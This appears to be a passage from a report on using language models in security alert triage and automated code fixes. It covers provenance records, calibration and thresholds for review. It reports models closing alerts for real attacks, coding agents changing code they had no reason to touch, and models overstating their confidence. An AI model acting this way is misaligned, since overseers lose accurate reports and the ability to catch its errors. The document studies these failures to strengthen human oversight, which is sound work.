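A second scenario offers some reassurance. It had 337 alerts, 20 of them related to an attack, and the attacks were more varied, including password cracking and data theft. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and escalated two harmless alerts. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist's verdict, but their agreement added very little support because they used the same incomplete evidence.

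Results also depend heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 in AIDA, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of 54 attack alerts. The arrangement may therefore not make a given model safe.

### Attacks that disappear from the queue

An attack often raises several alerts, so closing one of them doesn't necessarily hide it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) therefore counts attacks that end up with no alert. The experiments use a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. Software combines weak signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert when the score is high enough. A language model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role and whether they are on call. If it answers "benign"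 with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes.

In the first test, the detectors noticed 39 of 73 attacks in a day and a half.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks left with no alert, of 39 | Remaining alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) | 88% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 (28%) | 80% |

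The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. Closing so many alerts raised the share worth reading from just over half to nearly nine in ten, which would probably lead an analyst to trust the system more. But the analyst couldn't tell from the queue that the models had also closed the alerts for a third or more of the detected attacks.

Gemini 4 is a current model, so old technology can't explain these losses, though it could perhaps explain the ALERT-BENCH results. Neither model ever cited an event that was missing from its input, so invented evidence wasn't the cause either. When the alert concerned a real attack, 68% of the events Gemini 4 cited belonged to that attack, yet it often classified them as harmless. A reviewer who confirmed only that the cited events existed would have approved these verdicts, much as a reader may accept a sentence because its link works.

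In the last row of the table, the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. This limit recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had erased, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

Canale also simulated acting directly on verdicts. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the system immediately isolated the affected person or machine after a confident "malicious" verdict and closed the alert after a "benign" one, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. Two of its 16 actions a day affected people or machines that were not involved in an attack.

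### Letting fixed rules decide what a model may close

The best arrangement in Canale's experiments gives the model much less to decide. An alert passes through these steps:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container (the isolated space it runs in), go straight to analysts.
2. Software combines the other signals and spreads risk between linked identities, so that a suspicious laptop also raises the score of its owner.
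3. Any resulting alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without a call to the model.
4. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts and can close one only by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. Everything else goes to analysts.

Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated two-day periods, fixed its settings, and then generated three fresh periods.

| Simulated periods | Attacks detected | Detected attacks that depended on the model | Erased by the model | False alarms a day, without and with the model |
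|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 127 of 209 | 25 | 0 | 17.8 and 5.8 |
| Fresh three | 128 of 216 | 23 | 4 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

In the original periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model answered. The other 25 depended on its answer, and it erased none of them. In the fresh periods, it erased 4 of the 23 attacks left to it. Canale concludes that the lack of erasures at first was due to the first three periods rather than the pipeline. The combined results support this, since the model erased 4 of 48 such attacks over all six periods, about 8%, and at that rate it would erase none of 25 about one time in nine.

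The detection stage seems to matter more than the fixed rules, which Canale credits with making the model usable. With no limits on closing, Gemini 4 erased only 4 of the 127 attacks detected by this improved stage, compared with 12 of 39 in the first test, which used a simpler one. Spreading risk between linked identities gives most attacks several alerts, and the model has to close them all to erase the attack. On the original three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed it attack events, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. Adding the limits on closing kept the last four attacks from being erased but added about 2.5 false alarms a day. Checking the risk score before calling the model avoided 19% of the calls without changing any decisions, since the model couldn't have closed those alerts anyway.

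Because of the duplicate alerts, analysts have to open about four case files per detected attack, compared with about two when risk doesn't spread between identities.

The confidence limit works only if the model's confidence varies. Canale also trained small models to do the triage on examples that always stated a confidence of 0.9. The models then gave 0.9 for every verdict, so every verdict passed the limit. One model erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. A version trained for longer erased none, but it left 10.2 false alarms a day. A separately trained estimate of whether a verdict is right might work better as a limit than the model's stated confidence.

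The fixed rules also miss attacks that the detectors miss. Canale adjusted the detection rules with 16 types of attack in mind, then wrote ten more types. On the original three periods, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the new types (17%). The language model had almost no part in this difference, because most of the new attacks never produced an alert for it to read. A policy that sends high-risk alerts to people protects only against attacks that the detectors score as risky. Trusting a well-performing detector can therefore mislead a team even before any model writes a verdict.

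These results come from a simulation with every log available and about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than any real company faces. Canale's detectors did much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include the activity of a team hired to act as attackers. They detected that team only once without exceeding 100 false alarms a day. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect. The distinction between closing an alert and losing an attack applies in any setting, as does the need to test on attacks that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

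### When people review the result

GitHub's Security Lab, which looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, uses a model differently in triage. The team runs CodeQL on many projects and gets many false alarms. Some alerts concern GitHub Actions, the automated workflows that build and release a project's software. CodeQL may warn that an outsider could run code with the project's privileges even though only maintainers can start that workflow, or someone has disabled it. Such safeguards take many forms, so they are hard to describe in a fixed rule, but a person can often recognize them easily.

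The model works through small tasks, each with a fresh context. It first collects facts about the alert, such as which events start the workflow and what permissions the workflow has, and must give a file and line number for each fact. It then checks these facts against a list of common reasons such alerts are false. If this doesn't rule out the alert, the model writes a report with the relevant code, and a further step checks that the report is complete and consistent. A person reviews the result before the team reports a vulnerability.

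Here the model adds evidence that the scanner didn't have, in a form that a reviewer can check in minutes. The team found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the model could only fetch and search files, not run the code or try an attack.

The team also used ordinary code instead of the model to answer some questions. At first, the team asked the model to list the events that start a workflow, but it sometimes listed only a few or reached inconsistent conclusions about the workflow's privileges. The team then wrote tools to identify the events and privileges. This replaces generated claims with reliable signals and leaves the model with the questions that code can't answer.

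GitHub reports the 30 vulnerabilities but not how many real ones the model dismissed. One of its rules carries the same risk as the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH. If a report lacks information, for example because the model couldn't trace any input that an attacker controls, the system dismisses it as a probable false alarm. This is a reasonable way for a research team to save time, because a project is no worse off if the team overlooks its flaw. In a security operations centre, the same rule could close an alert about an attack in progress.

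When reviewers dismiss an alert, they record the reason, and the model can apply that reason to later alerts in the same project. This gives the model local knowledge that is hard to find in the code. But one mistaken reason could lead the model to dismiss many alerts, and each dismissal would appear to have a person's judgment behind it.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a trial of a similar division of labour in a working security operations centre. An assistant gathered evidence from several systems and drafted a report, and analysts made the final decision. The researchers chose this role for the assistant because collecting the evidence was mostly repetitive, while the decision depended on knowledge of the organization. They told analysts to treat the output as support for a decision, not as an authoritative judgment.

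Such reviews are less likely to catch wrong closures when people check "benign" verdicts less carefully. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found far more malicious emails for the time they spent. They examined the emails it called malicious as carefully as before, but they examined those it called benign less carefully, and agreed with its verdict on them much more often than analysts who worked without it. The paper concludes that showing people these emails has little benefit and that the agent should close them automatically. But the analysts' reduced care shows that their review was a weak check, not that automatic closing is safe. Its safety depends on how many of the agent's "benign" verdicts are wrong, which can't be determined from the agreement of analysts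 who weren't checking them closely.

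## Recording what supports each claim

An analyst who glances at a "benign" verdict and agrees can leave the same approval on file as one who spent an hour investigating. Later readers can tell the two apart if the provenance record includes what the analyst checked as well as what they concluded.

### The fields of a record

A record that guards against trust laundering needs seven fields:

1. The claim, written as one statement that can be true or false on its own.
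2. The step that produced it, such as a scanner rule, a model or a person.
3. The evidence available to that step.
4. The check, if any.
5. The question that the check answers.
6. The result, which is verified, rejected or unresolved.
7. The version of the material under examination, and the date.

The four statements in the scanner report might have these entries (the dates are invented).

| Field | Alert | Cause | Severity | Fix |
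|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | User input reaches this query without sanitization | The programmer relied on a login check that does not cover this page | An attacker could read every customer record | The rewritten query closes the alert |
| Produced by | CodeQL's SQL injection rule | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Evidence | Path from the web request to the query | Alert, code snippets, help text for the rule | The same | The same |
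| Check | The rule itself | None | None | Second CodeQL scan |
| Question | Does the rule find a path? | – | – | Does the rule still find a path? |
| Result | Verified | Unresolved | Unresolved | Verified |
| Version and date | Old code, 1 December | Old code, 1 December | Old code, 1 December | New code, 2 December |

"Verified" means only that the check's result supports the claim. The alert could still be a false alarm, and the rule's precision shows how likely that is. A claim that users can still look up names after the fix would need its own entry.

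Writing down the question exposes claims that a check would only partly support. Reading the login code would show whether the login check covers this page, but not what the programmer was thinking, so the second half of the model's explanation might never be resolved.

Software can fill in most of the alert's entry. CodeQL can export its alerts in SARIF, a common format for scanner results defined in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2023). According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, the file includes the rule, a message, the location and, for rules that trace data, the path. A person has to write the question only once per rule, since it is the same for every alert from that rule.

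For cited answers, the question field needs more care. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, lists five conditions that current systems often confuse: a citation is present, the source is relevant, it supports the claim, it contradicts the claim, or the answer omits evidence. A record containing only "citation checked" could mean any of these.

### What older standards record

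Standards for data lineage, the history of where data came from, already cover several of these fields. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model from the web standards body W3C, describes that history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity uses and produces entities, and an agent bears some responsibility for what happens. In the scanner example, the alert and the explanation are entities, and the model's run is the activity that used the alert and produced the explanation.

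W3C points out that an activity can use something without the result deriving from it. A painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas. Likewise, software can list everything in a model's prompt, but a code snippet in the prompt may not have influenced the model's explanation. The evidence field should therefore list what the model received, without implying that the claim rests on all of it. PROV also leaves readers of the history to judge quality, so a PROV record of a hallucination could be complete and accurate.

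A test result needs to be recorded with the version of the rules that produced it. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a US government standard for security checklists, warns that a result has meaning only relative to those rules. In one of its examples, choosing a stricter profile raises the required password length from 8 to 14 characters, so "pass" alone would not show which length the computer had satisfied.

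### Rules for passing records on

Three rules keep a claim's status from rising by accident as it moves between components:

- A rewritten claim keeps its status.
- A combined claim takes the status of its weakest necessary part.
- Only a named check may raise a status.

Keeping a claim's status when it is rewritten prevents the loss seen in the labelled-handoff experiment, where models' summaries presented hunches as established facts. But this rule is safe only if the meaning stays the same. If a model rewrites "user input reaches this query" as "attackers can take over the database", it has made a new claim, which should start as unresolved. The rule is too strict when a rewrite weakens a rejected claim, because the weaker claim may still be true. For example, showing that an attacker can't read every customer record doesn't rule out that they can read some.

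Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that had no evidence for or against them through chains of five steps. At each step, a small model summarized the claim for the next. When the models passed on only text, 62.67% of the claims kept their meaning if the same model did all five steps, and 31.33% did if a different model did each step. When the models also passed on each claim's support status, source, evidence and history, the figures rose to 96.95% and 95.73%.

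The record may not explain all of the improvement. Models with the record returned the claim in its own data field, while the others wrote a plain summary, and the separate field may itself encourage copying. Cao and Dou did not test the two changes separately.

The weakest-part rule applies to statements such as "the new query removes the flaw and the lookup still works". The second scan supports the first half, but the whole statement is unresolved until someone tests the lookup. Any inference also counts as a part. Even if a team verifies that user input reaches the query and that the database account can read every record, the conclusion that an outsider could read those records still depends on whether outsiders can reach the page.

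This rule is too strict if it counts parts that the claim doesn't depend on. A melting point measured in a laboratory doesn't become doubtful because a blog repeats it. The rule is too lenient for probabilities, because a claim with several uncertain parts is usually less likely to be right than its weakest part.

Requiring a named check keeps an unresolved claim from being marked verified just because it was repeated or a second model agreed with it. This requirement can be too strict about knowledge that people build up gradually. For example, an engineer who has maintained the login code for years may recognize the cause immediately. The team could then record "recognized by the maintainer, from memory" as the check, and readers could decide how much weight to give it. A model's verdict can also be a named check if its error rate is known. Naming a check doesn't guarantee that it supports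 the claim, since a named test may never run the changed line.

### Verified, rejected and unresolved

A claim is verified if a check supported it, rejected if a check contradicted it, and unresolved if no check ran or the check was inconclusive. A system with only the first two labels has to mislabel unresolved claims.

In the earlier calculation, a gate raised the share of right fixes among 1,000 reports from 57% to 76%. Suppose the test server is down for 200 of these reports, regardless of how good their fixes are, and the pipeline counts the missing results as passes. Then only 71% of the passing fixes are right, and only 57% of the 200 untested ones are. If the pipeline counts the missing results as failures, it discards 114 right fixes. If it records them separately as "unresolved", the team can run the tests later.

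A claim can be unresolved for several reasons, which call for different responses. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* distinguishes an error during a check, a rule that contains no check, and a case where the scanner can't find what it needs to evaluate. Members of the SARIF committee discuss a similar distinction in OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019), between "open", where the tool needs more information from the user to decide, and "review", where a person needs to examine the code.

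A verified claim can also become unresolved again when something it depends on changes. If a developer edits the new query after the second scan, the scan no longer covers the code that users will run. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes listing what each result depends on, such as the source code, the tool or the hardware. A change to one of these then invalidates only the results that depend on it. If the list might be incomplete, the team repeats more checks, because something missing from the list may have changed.

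### Enforcing status in code

A team can ask a model to follow these rules, but models don't always comply. In Cao and Dou's chain of five different models, the fourth, Mistral 7B, returned the complete record only 64.6% of the time. The fifth model scored 99.93%, but this measured only whether it copied the record it received, including any damage. Ordinary software copies data reliably, so there is little reason to have a model do it. The model could instead refer to a claim by number, and software could insert the stored wording and status.

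Koch goes further and uses code to decide which evidence counts before a system merges or releases anything. Each piece of evidence lists its result, its source and the properties it is supposed to establish. A separate profile, which the agent can't edit, lists the properties that each source may establish. The code trusts only the overlap:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here e is a piece of evidence and Cap(source(e)) is the list for its source. A required claim counts as supported only if the passing evidence covers every property the claim needs and no evidence for the claim shows a failure or an error. Merging the rewritten query might require that the scanner no longer finds the path, the lookup works, and a maintainer has approved the change. CodeQL may establish only the first of these properties. If a model's review includes "approved by a maintainer" among its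 properties, the code rejects the review as evidence.

Requiring that no check has failed keeps a passing check from hiding a failed one, but it also lets a single unreliable test block a good fix. Someone with authority can then grant an exception, which the system records as "waived", not "pass". Koch has shown that software can apply these rules to prepared scenarios, but hasn't yet tested whether they reduce defects in real projects.

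*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) ranks sources instead of individual claims. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web results. Code assigns the rank based on how the text arrived, regardless of what it says. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest rank among them, and only an authorization from outside the text can raise it. One web page can therefore lower the rank of a whole answer, even if the answer didn't need it.

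The system also tells the model the order of the ranks and labels each block of text with its rank. In 25 test cases, a relevant fact, such as the languages in which the Sydney Opera House offers tours, appeared only on a web page. The system credited the fact to its source in 92% of these cases, compared with 0% for the same model when it received all the text in one block. The single block didn't identify the sources, so the model could hardly have credited them. The result therefore shows that the method works, but not that it works better than other ways of labelling sources.

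When sources conflicted, the system followed the higher-ranked one in all 40 tests. This makes sense only if the ranks reflect reliability, but an outdated company document would outrank a current web page.

Shkolnikov proves that lower-ranked text can't authorize an action or change which task the system performs. The proof doesn't cover the wording of the answer, which the model still writes, so the 92% is measured rather than guaranteed. In the scanner example, code could keep the unresolved severity claim from triggering an emergency shutdown, but it couldn't stop the model from writing "CodeQL found that every customer record is exposed". The dashboard should therefore take each claim's status from the record and display it outside the model's text.

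### Showing the status to readers

The scanner dashboard could replace its single "Detected" badge with lines like these:

- Detected by CodeQL: user input reaches this query without sanitization.
- Written by AI, no check yet: an attacker could read every customer record.
- Written by AI: a rewritten query. A second CodeQL scan no longer finds the path. Nobody has tested the lookup.

Each line separates detected from generated content and describes the check in words that are hard to misread as claiming more than was checked. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes research interfaces with related features. InkSync highlights generated text that appears to add information and prompts the user to verify it, while Traceable Texts links phrases in a summary to the matching phrases in the source. Highlighting additions would suit the scanner report well because it would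 mark where the generated text goes beyond the alert.

What readers see when they check a claim also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages from it, or another model's explanation. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published averages.

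| Material to consult | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time for a correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The explanation saved time but made people miss far more errors. By the gate formula, a person's acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 3.5 with the article, 4.4 with the passages and 1.6 with the explanation. People who read explanations also trusted the answering AI more, rating their trust 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

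The instructions help explain this. The experimenters told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes argued against a wrong answer. A display that describes a justification as a check can thus cause the problem it should prevent. Showing the flagged lines of code would probably help a developer more than a generated account of why the alert is right.

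In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a display that counts verified claims. Each of the 81 participants rated three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| Display beside the text | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Count of verified claims, such as "5/5" | 3.93 | 8.08 |

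The count helped people distinguish true from false texts much better than the AI label did. In this experiment, true texts with the label scored higher than those without it, although Zhang and colleagues argue that AI labels make readers distrust accurate text. The false text with a count was always the one about matcha tea, so some of the differences may come from the topics.

The larger problem is that the experimenters made every count correct. When they tested a real automatic score on 200 generated answers, it ranked a true answer above a false one only 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. One reason is that many web pages also support popular misconceptions. A product that combined the persuasive display with this score would make some false answers more believable.

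Even a correct count can mislead if readers take "unverified" to mean "false". They would have been right here, because every text with no verified claims was a fabrication. But a true report of something new might also have no other sources yet. A display should therefore use different wording for "we found no source" and "a source contradicts this".

### Objections to keeping records

Records can be wrong, and in the labelled-handoff experiment, models that received a wrong label nearly always repeated the mistake. PROV allows a record to have its own provenance, which helps a team find out who or what made the error, but that second record can be wrong too. It is safer to let software fill in every field it can and have people check a sample of the rest.

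They also take time and money. The automatic score in Zhang and colleagues' test took about 17 to 26 seconds per answer. Shkolnikov's system needs an extra model call for each lower-ranked type of source, although it completed 22 of 30 ordinary tasks, compared with 23 without the ranking. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, so a full record for each is hard to justify. A team can start with the claims that someone will act on, such as a severity rating used to decide whether to wake an engineer at night.

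Many readers won't open the records. In *VizCopilot*'s (2025) user study, people were less likely to check a chatbot's answer when their question felt simple, and they often misjudged whether it was. This is a good reason to put the status beside the claim instead of behind a link. Software can still use records that people don't read. For example, a rule can block unresolved fixes however busy the reviewer is.

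The most troubling objection is that the record may itself lend authority to a claim. In interviews for *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), designers trusted an AI tool more because it offered ways to verify its output. One said that being able to compare answers increased their trust even when the tool's "double check" result was unavailable. An empty "Check" field might reassure some readers in the same way, so the dashboard should display "no check yet".

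Some evidence suggests that a label can encourage people to use generated material without stopping them from checking it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) examines a university course that labelled its study materials "AI-generated and academically verified". A named tutor had checked, among other things, that definitions matched the slides and that the course documents supported the quiz answers. In interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to engage with the materials, but not to stop checking them. This evidence is weak because it comes from an interviewer's notes, not from a test of whether students caught errors.

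The label also left out what the tutor had checked. It would look the same even if the slides changed the following year and nobody checked the materials against the new version. Adding the tutor's name, the checks, the version of the slides and the date would let students see when the verification was out of date.

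## Measuring each step and deciding what it may do

A provenance record shows which check a claim has passed, but not how often claims that pass it are right. A team has to measure that on its own cases. It also has to measure each step as well as the finished report, because a wrong fix can come from a false alert, a bad diagnosis, a badly written change or a gate that lets too much through, and each needs a different remedy.

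### Testing one step at a time

| What the team tests | What it uses | Fault the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | Code with known flaws, and code known to be safe | Missed flaws and false alarms |
| The model, with true alerts | Alerts that experts have confirmed | Wrong diagnoses and bad fixes despite a good start |
| The model, with false alerts | Alerts that experts have rejected | A habit of repairing whatever the scanner flags |
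| The gate | Fixes known to be right, and fixes known to be wrong | Wrong fixes that pass and right ones that fail |
| The whole chain | Ordinary alerts, with experts judging the final output | Problems that appear only when the steps run together |

A detector can look almost perfect in testing but do much worse on kinds of input that the test didn't include. Canale trained a program to recognize malware from the raw bytes of a file. It wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools kept out of its training. The program had partly learned to recognize the tools instead of the malware.

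A team testing the model should score each of its claims separately. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark on insider threats, eight of ten models did equally well at triage, but only two of those eight scored perfectly on the final verdict. All ten recognized that a phone scam had occurred. Only those two worked out that the account holder was the victim, not the culprit.

Giving a model false signals tests whether it questions what it receives. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35–65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first, and to stop if it was gone, helped considerably. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, then left the code alone 88.5% of the time, up from 60.5%.

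When an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, the same instruction raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged from 77.3% to 93.6%. A team that tested only with false signals would have seen the improvement but not this increase in errors.

Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of the gate, as with the kernel warnings described earlier. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions and was correct 84% of the time, but approving every answer would have scored about 81%. So the team needs separate pass rates for right and wrong outputs. The wrong outputs should include mistakes the model made itself, since planted errors may be easier to catch. A test with planted errors also can't measure how common errors are in ordinary work (*Jev-LiteMAS*, 2026).

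In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested a gate at Google that put a repair agent's patches through ordinary checks and a model's review. On 174 bugs with known fixes, only 11% of the agent's attempts passed a hidden test for the bug, compared with 29% of the patches that got through the gate, so the gate multiplied the odds of passing by about 3.3. Skipping bugs that a model judged too hard and using stricter settings raised the share to 53%, but almost half the patches a developer received would still have been wrong.

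Finally, the team compares the result for the whole chain with the one the chain formula predicts. If the separate tests predict that 76% of passing fixes are right but experts find that only 60% are, the steps may share errors, a handoff may lose information, or the agent may be retrying until something passes.

### An audit of the scanner example

Suppose experts examine a random sample of 200 generated fixes that passed the gate and find that 154 (77%) are right and 46 are wrong. (These figures and the costs below are invented.) The 95% confidence interval is about 71–82%, which includes the 76% calculated earlier but not the scanner's 95%.

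The 77% belongs beside the fix because it measures how often the fixes are right, while the scanner's precision measures how often the alerts are true. The 77% also already reflects the errors of every earlier step and whatever the gate caught. The dashboard could display "Written by AI. In an audit of 200 fixes that passed the same checks, 77% were right."

This figure doesn't apply to the explanation or the severity rating, which experts would have to audit separately. The audit also can't show how many good fixes the gate rejected, because it samples only fixes that passed.

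The interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for a biased sample or mistakes by the experts. It is wider for smaller groups. If 40 of the 200 fixes concern SQL injection and 31 of those are right, their interval runs from about 62% to 88%.

### A trained calibrator for security verdicts

An audit gives an average, but a team may also want to know which fixes are likely to be wrong. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate which verdicts on security alerts were likely to be wrong. The study, published in July 2026 by the security company CrowdStrike, used Windows alerts that people had labelled malicious or benign. The researchers trained on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, chose their settings on 59,162 from the next two weeks, and tested on 42,686 from the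 following week.

The classifier is a version of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. It reads an alert, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers optimized its instructions automatically and trained it on reasoning that supported correct verdicts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. On the test alerts, 82.6% of its verdicts were right.

The probability the classifier assigns to its own verdict is useless as a measure of confidence. The classifier writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning already contains the answer, so the probability is close to 100% whether the verdict is right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues therefore trained another copy of Nemotron as a calibrator. It reads the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, then answers "correct" or "incorrect". The probabilities it assigns to those two words become the confidence score.

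Analysts said they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of the confident "benign" verdicts were right, and prioritizing alerts if 99% of the confident "malicious" verdicts were right. The researchers chose score thresholds that met these targets on the two-week set, then applied them to the following week. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that gave only a verdict and used its own probability as the score.

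| Confident verdicts | Precision, two-week set | Precision, following week | Share of all such alerts found, following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with calibrator | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Benign, simpler model | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Malicious, with calibrator | 99.0% | 98.9% | 53.0% |
| Malicious, simpler model | 99.0% | 98.3% | 34.7% |

The threshold for malicious alerts remained reliable, but the one for benign alerts did not. In the final week, 9.2% of the alerts the system would have closed were malicious, more than four times the 2% the analysts had accepted. Khanna and colleagues emphasize that the share of benign alerts their system found was 43 percentage points higher than the simpler model's. But the simpler model made far fewer wrong closures that week, so the comparison doesn't show how many more benign alerts the calibrator would find at an equal error rate.

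The calibrator had to be trained. An untrained model in the same role gave nearly every verdict the same confidence, so no threshold could separate the safe closures from the rest.

Some of the system's success may come from the detector's own record. Each alert can include the detection method's past accuracy and how often its alerts were real threats. In the paper's example, both figures appear in the classifier's reasons for calling an alert harmless. An early version of the instructions, made up of numerical cut-offs, reached about 87.5% accuracy on the two-week set, and the fully trained classifier reached 87.7% on a sample of that set. The researchers rejected the cut-offs as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, but the result suggests that the classifier could reach much of its accuracy with little reasoning. An analyst who already knows the detector's record should therefore not treat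 the verdict as fully independent evidence.

### Confidence stated by the model itself

Asking a model how sure it is takes much less work than training a calibrator, but recent results are poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review patches written by the same model for 100 difficult programming tasks and estimate the chance that each patch was right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on six sets of questions.

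| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Michael and colleagues | Average of 11 models | 88% | 79% |

Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. This may partly explain why the gap is much larger for the programming tasks.

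A team can correct an agent's average confidence by comparing its past confidence with past results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this kind of rescaling removed almost all the miscalibration. But rescaling can't improve how well the agent tells right patches from wrong ones. Given one of each, it would rate the right one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and penalized them for the gap between their confidence and the outcome. Five did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating a confidence of 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose stated confidence Canale's first triage experiment relied on, did worst, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

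Newer models still overestimate their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models that Choi and colleagues tested in October 2026, and it overestimated its accuracy on questions with images by 10 percentage points. The worst model overestimated by almost 60 points.

Stated confidence can still be useful as one input among several. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's content-moderation verdict was right. Its inputs included the language model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy unclear. For GPT-4o mini's verdicts on English texts, the estimated cost of errors and reviews was $38 with this predictor, compared with $132 with the best simpler method. Leaving out the stated confidence generally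 raised costs by about 5–15%. The predictor's gains were smaller on short videos, and for some models there were none.

### When to act without review

Let p be the probability that an output is right. A system should act on the output without review only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of review:

(1 − p) × cost of an unreviewed error < cost of review

This is the same as requiring p to exceed 1 − (cost of review / cost of an unreviewed error). If a wrong fix costs $2,000 on average and a review costs $60, the threshold is 1 − 60/2,000, or 97%. At 77%, merging the fix unreviewed has an expected cost of 0.23 × $2,000 = $460, which is more than the $60 review, so the fix needs review. Even at the top of the audit's interval, 82%, the expected cost is $360.

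Trust laundering can reverse this decision. If a wrong fix costs $1,000, the threshold is 94%. A team that applies the scanner's 95% to the fix will merge it without review, at an apparent expected cost of $50 when the real one is $230.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold and proves that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises the expected cost. It also finds that models don't reliably apply such a rule on their own. Given an accuracy figure for each case but no information about costs, GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once it was about 53% likely to be right, while GPT-5-nano waited until about 91%. Ordinary code can apply the rule consistently, so there is little reason to leave the decision to the model.

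The rule assumes that reviewers always catch errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adjusts it for reviewers who make mistakes by setting the threshold at the reviewer's accuracy minus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If the final decision is right 95% of the time after review, the threshold in the example falls from 97% to 92%. The fix still needs review, because the expected cost with review is $60 plus 0.05 × $2,000, or $160, which is lower than the expected cost without review.

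### Closing a case and escalating it

Wrongly closing an alert costs far more than needlessly escalating one, so the two actions need different thresholds. If a missed attack costs $20,000 on average and a review costs $60, a system may close only alerts that are more than 99.7% likely to be harmless, and should escalate the rest. Even when the chance of an attack is only 1%, closing the alert has an expected cost of $200, compared with $60 for a review.

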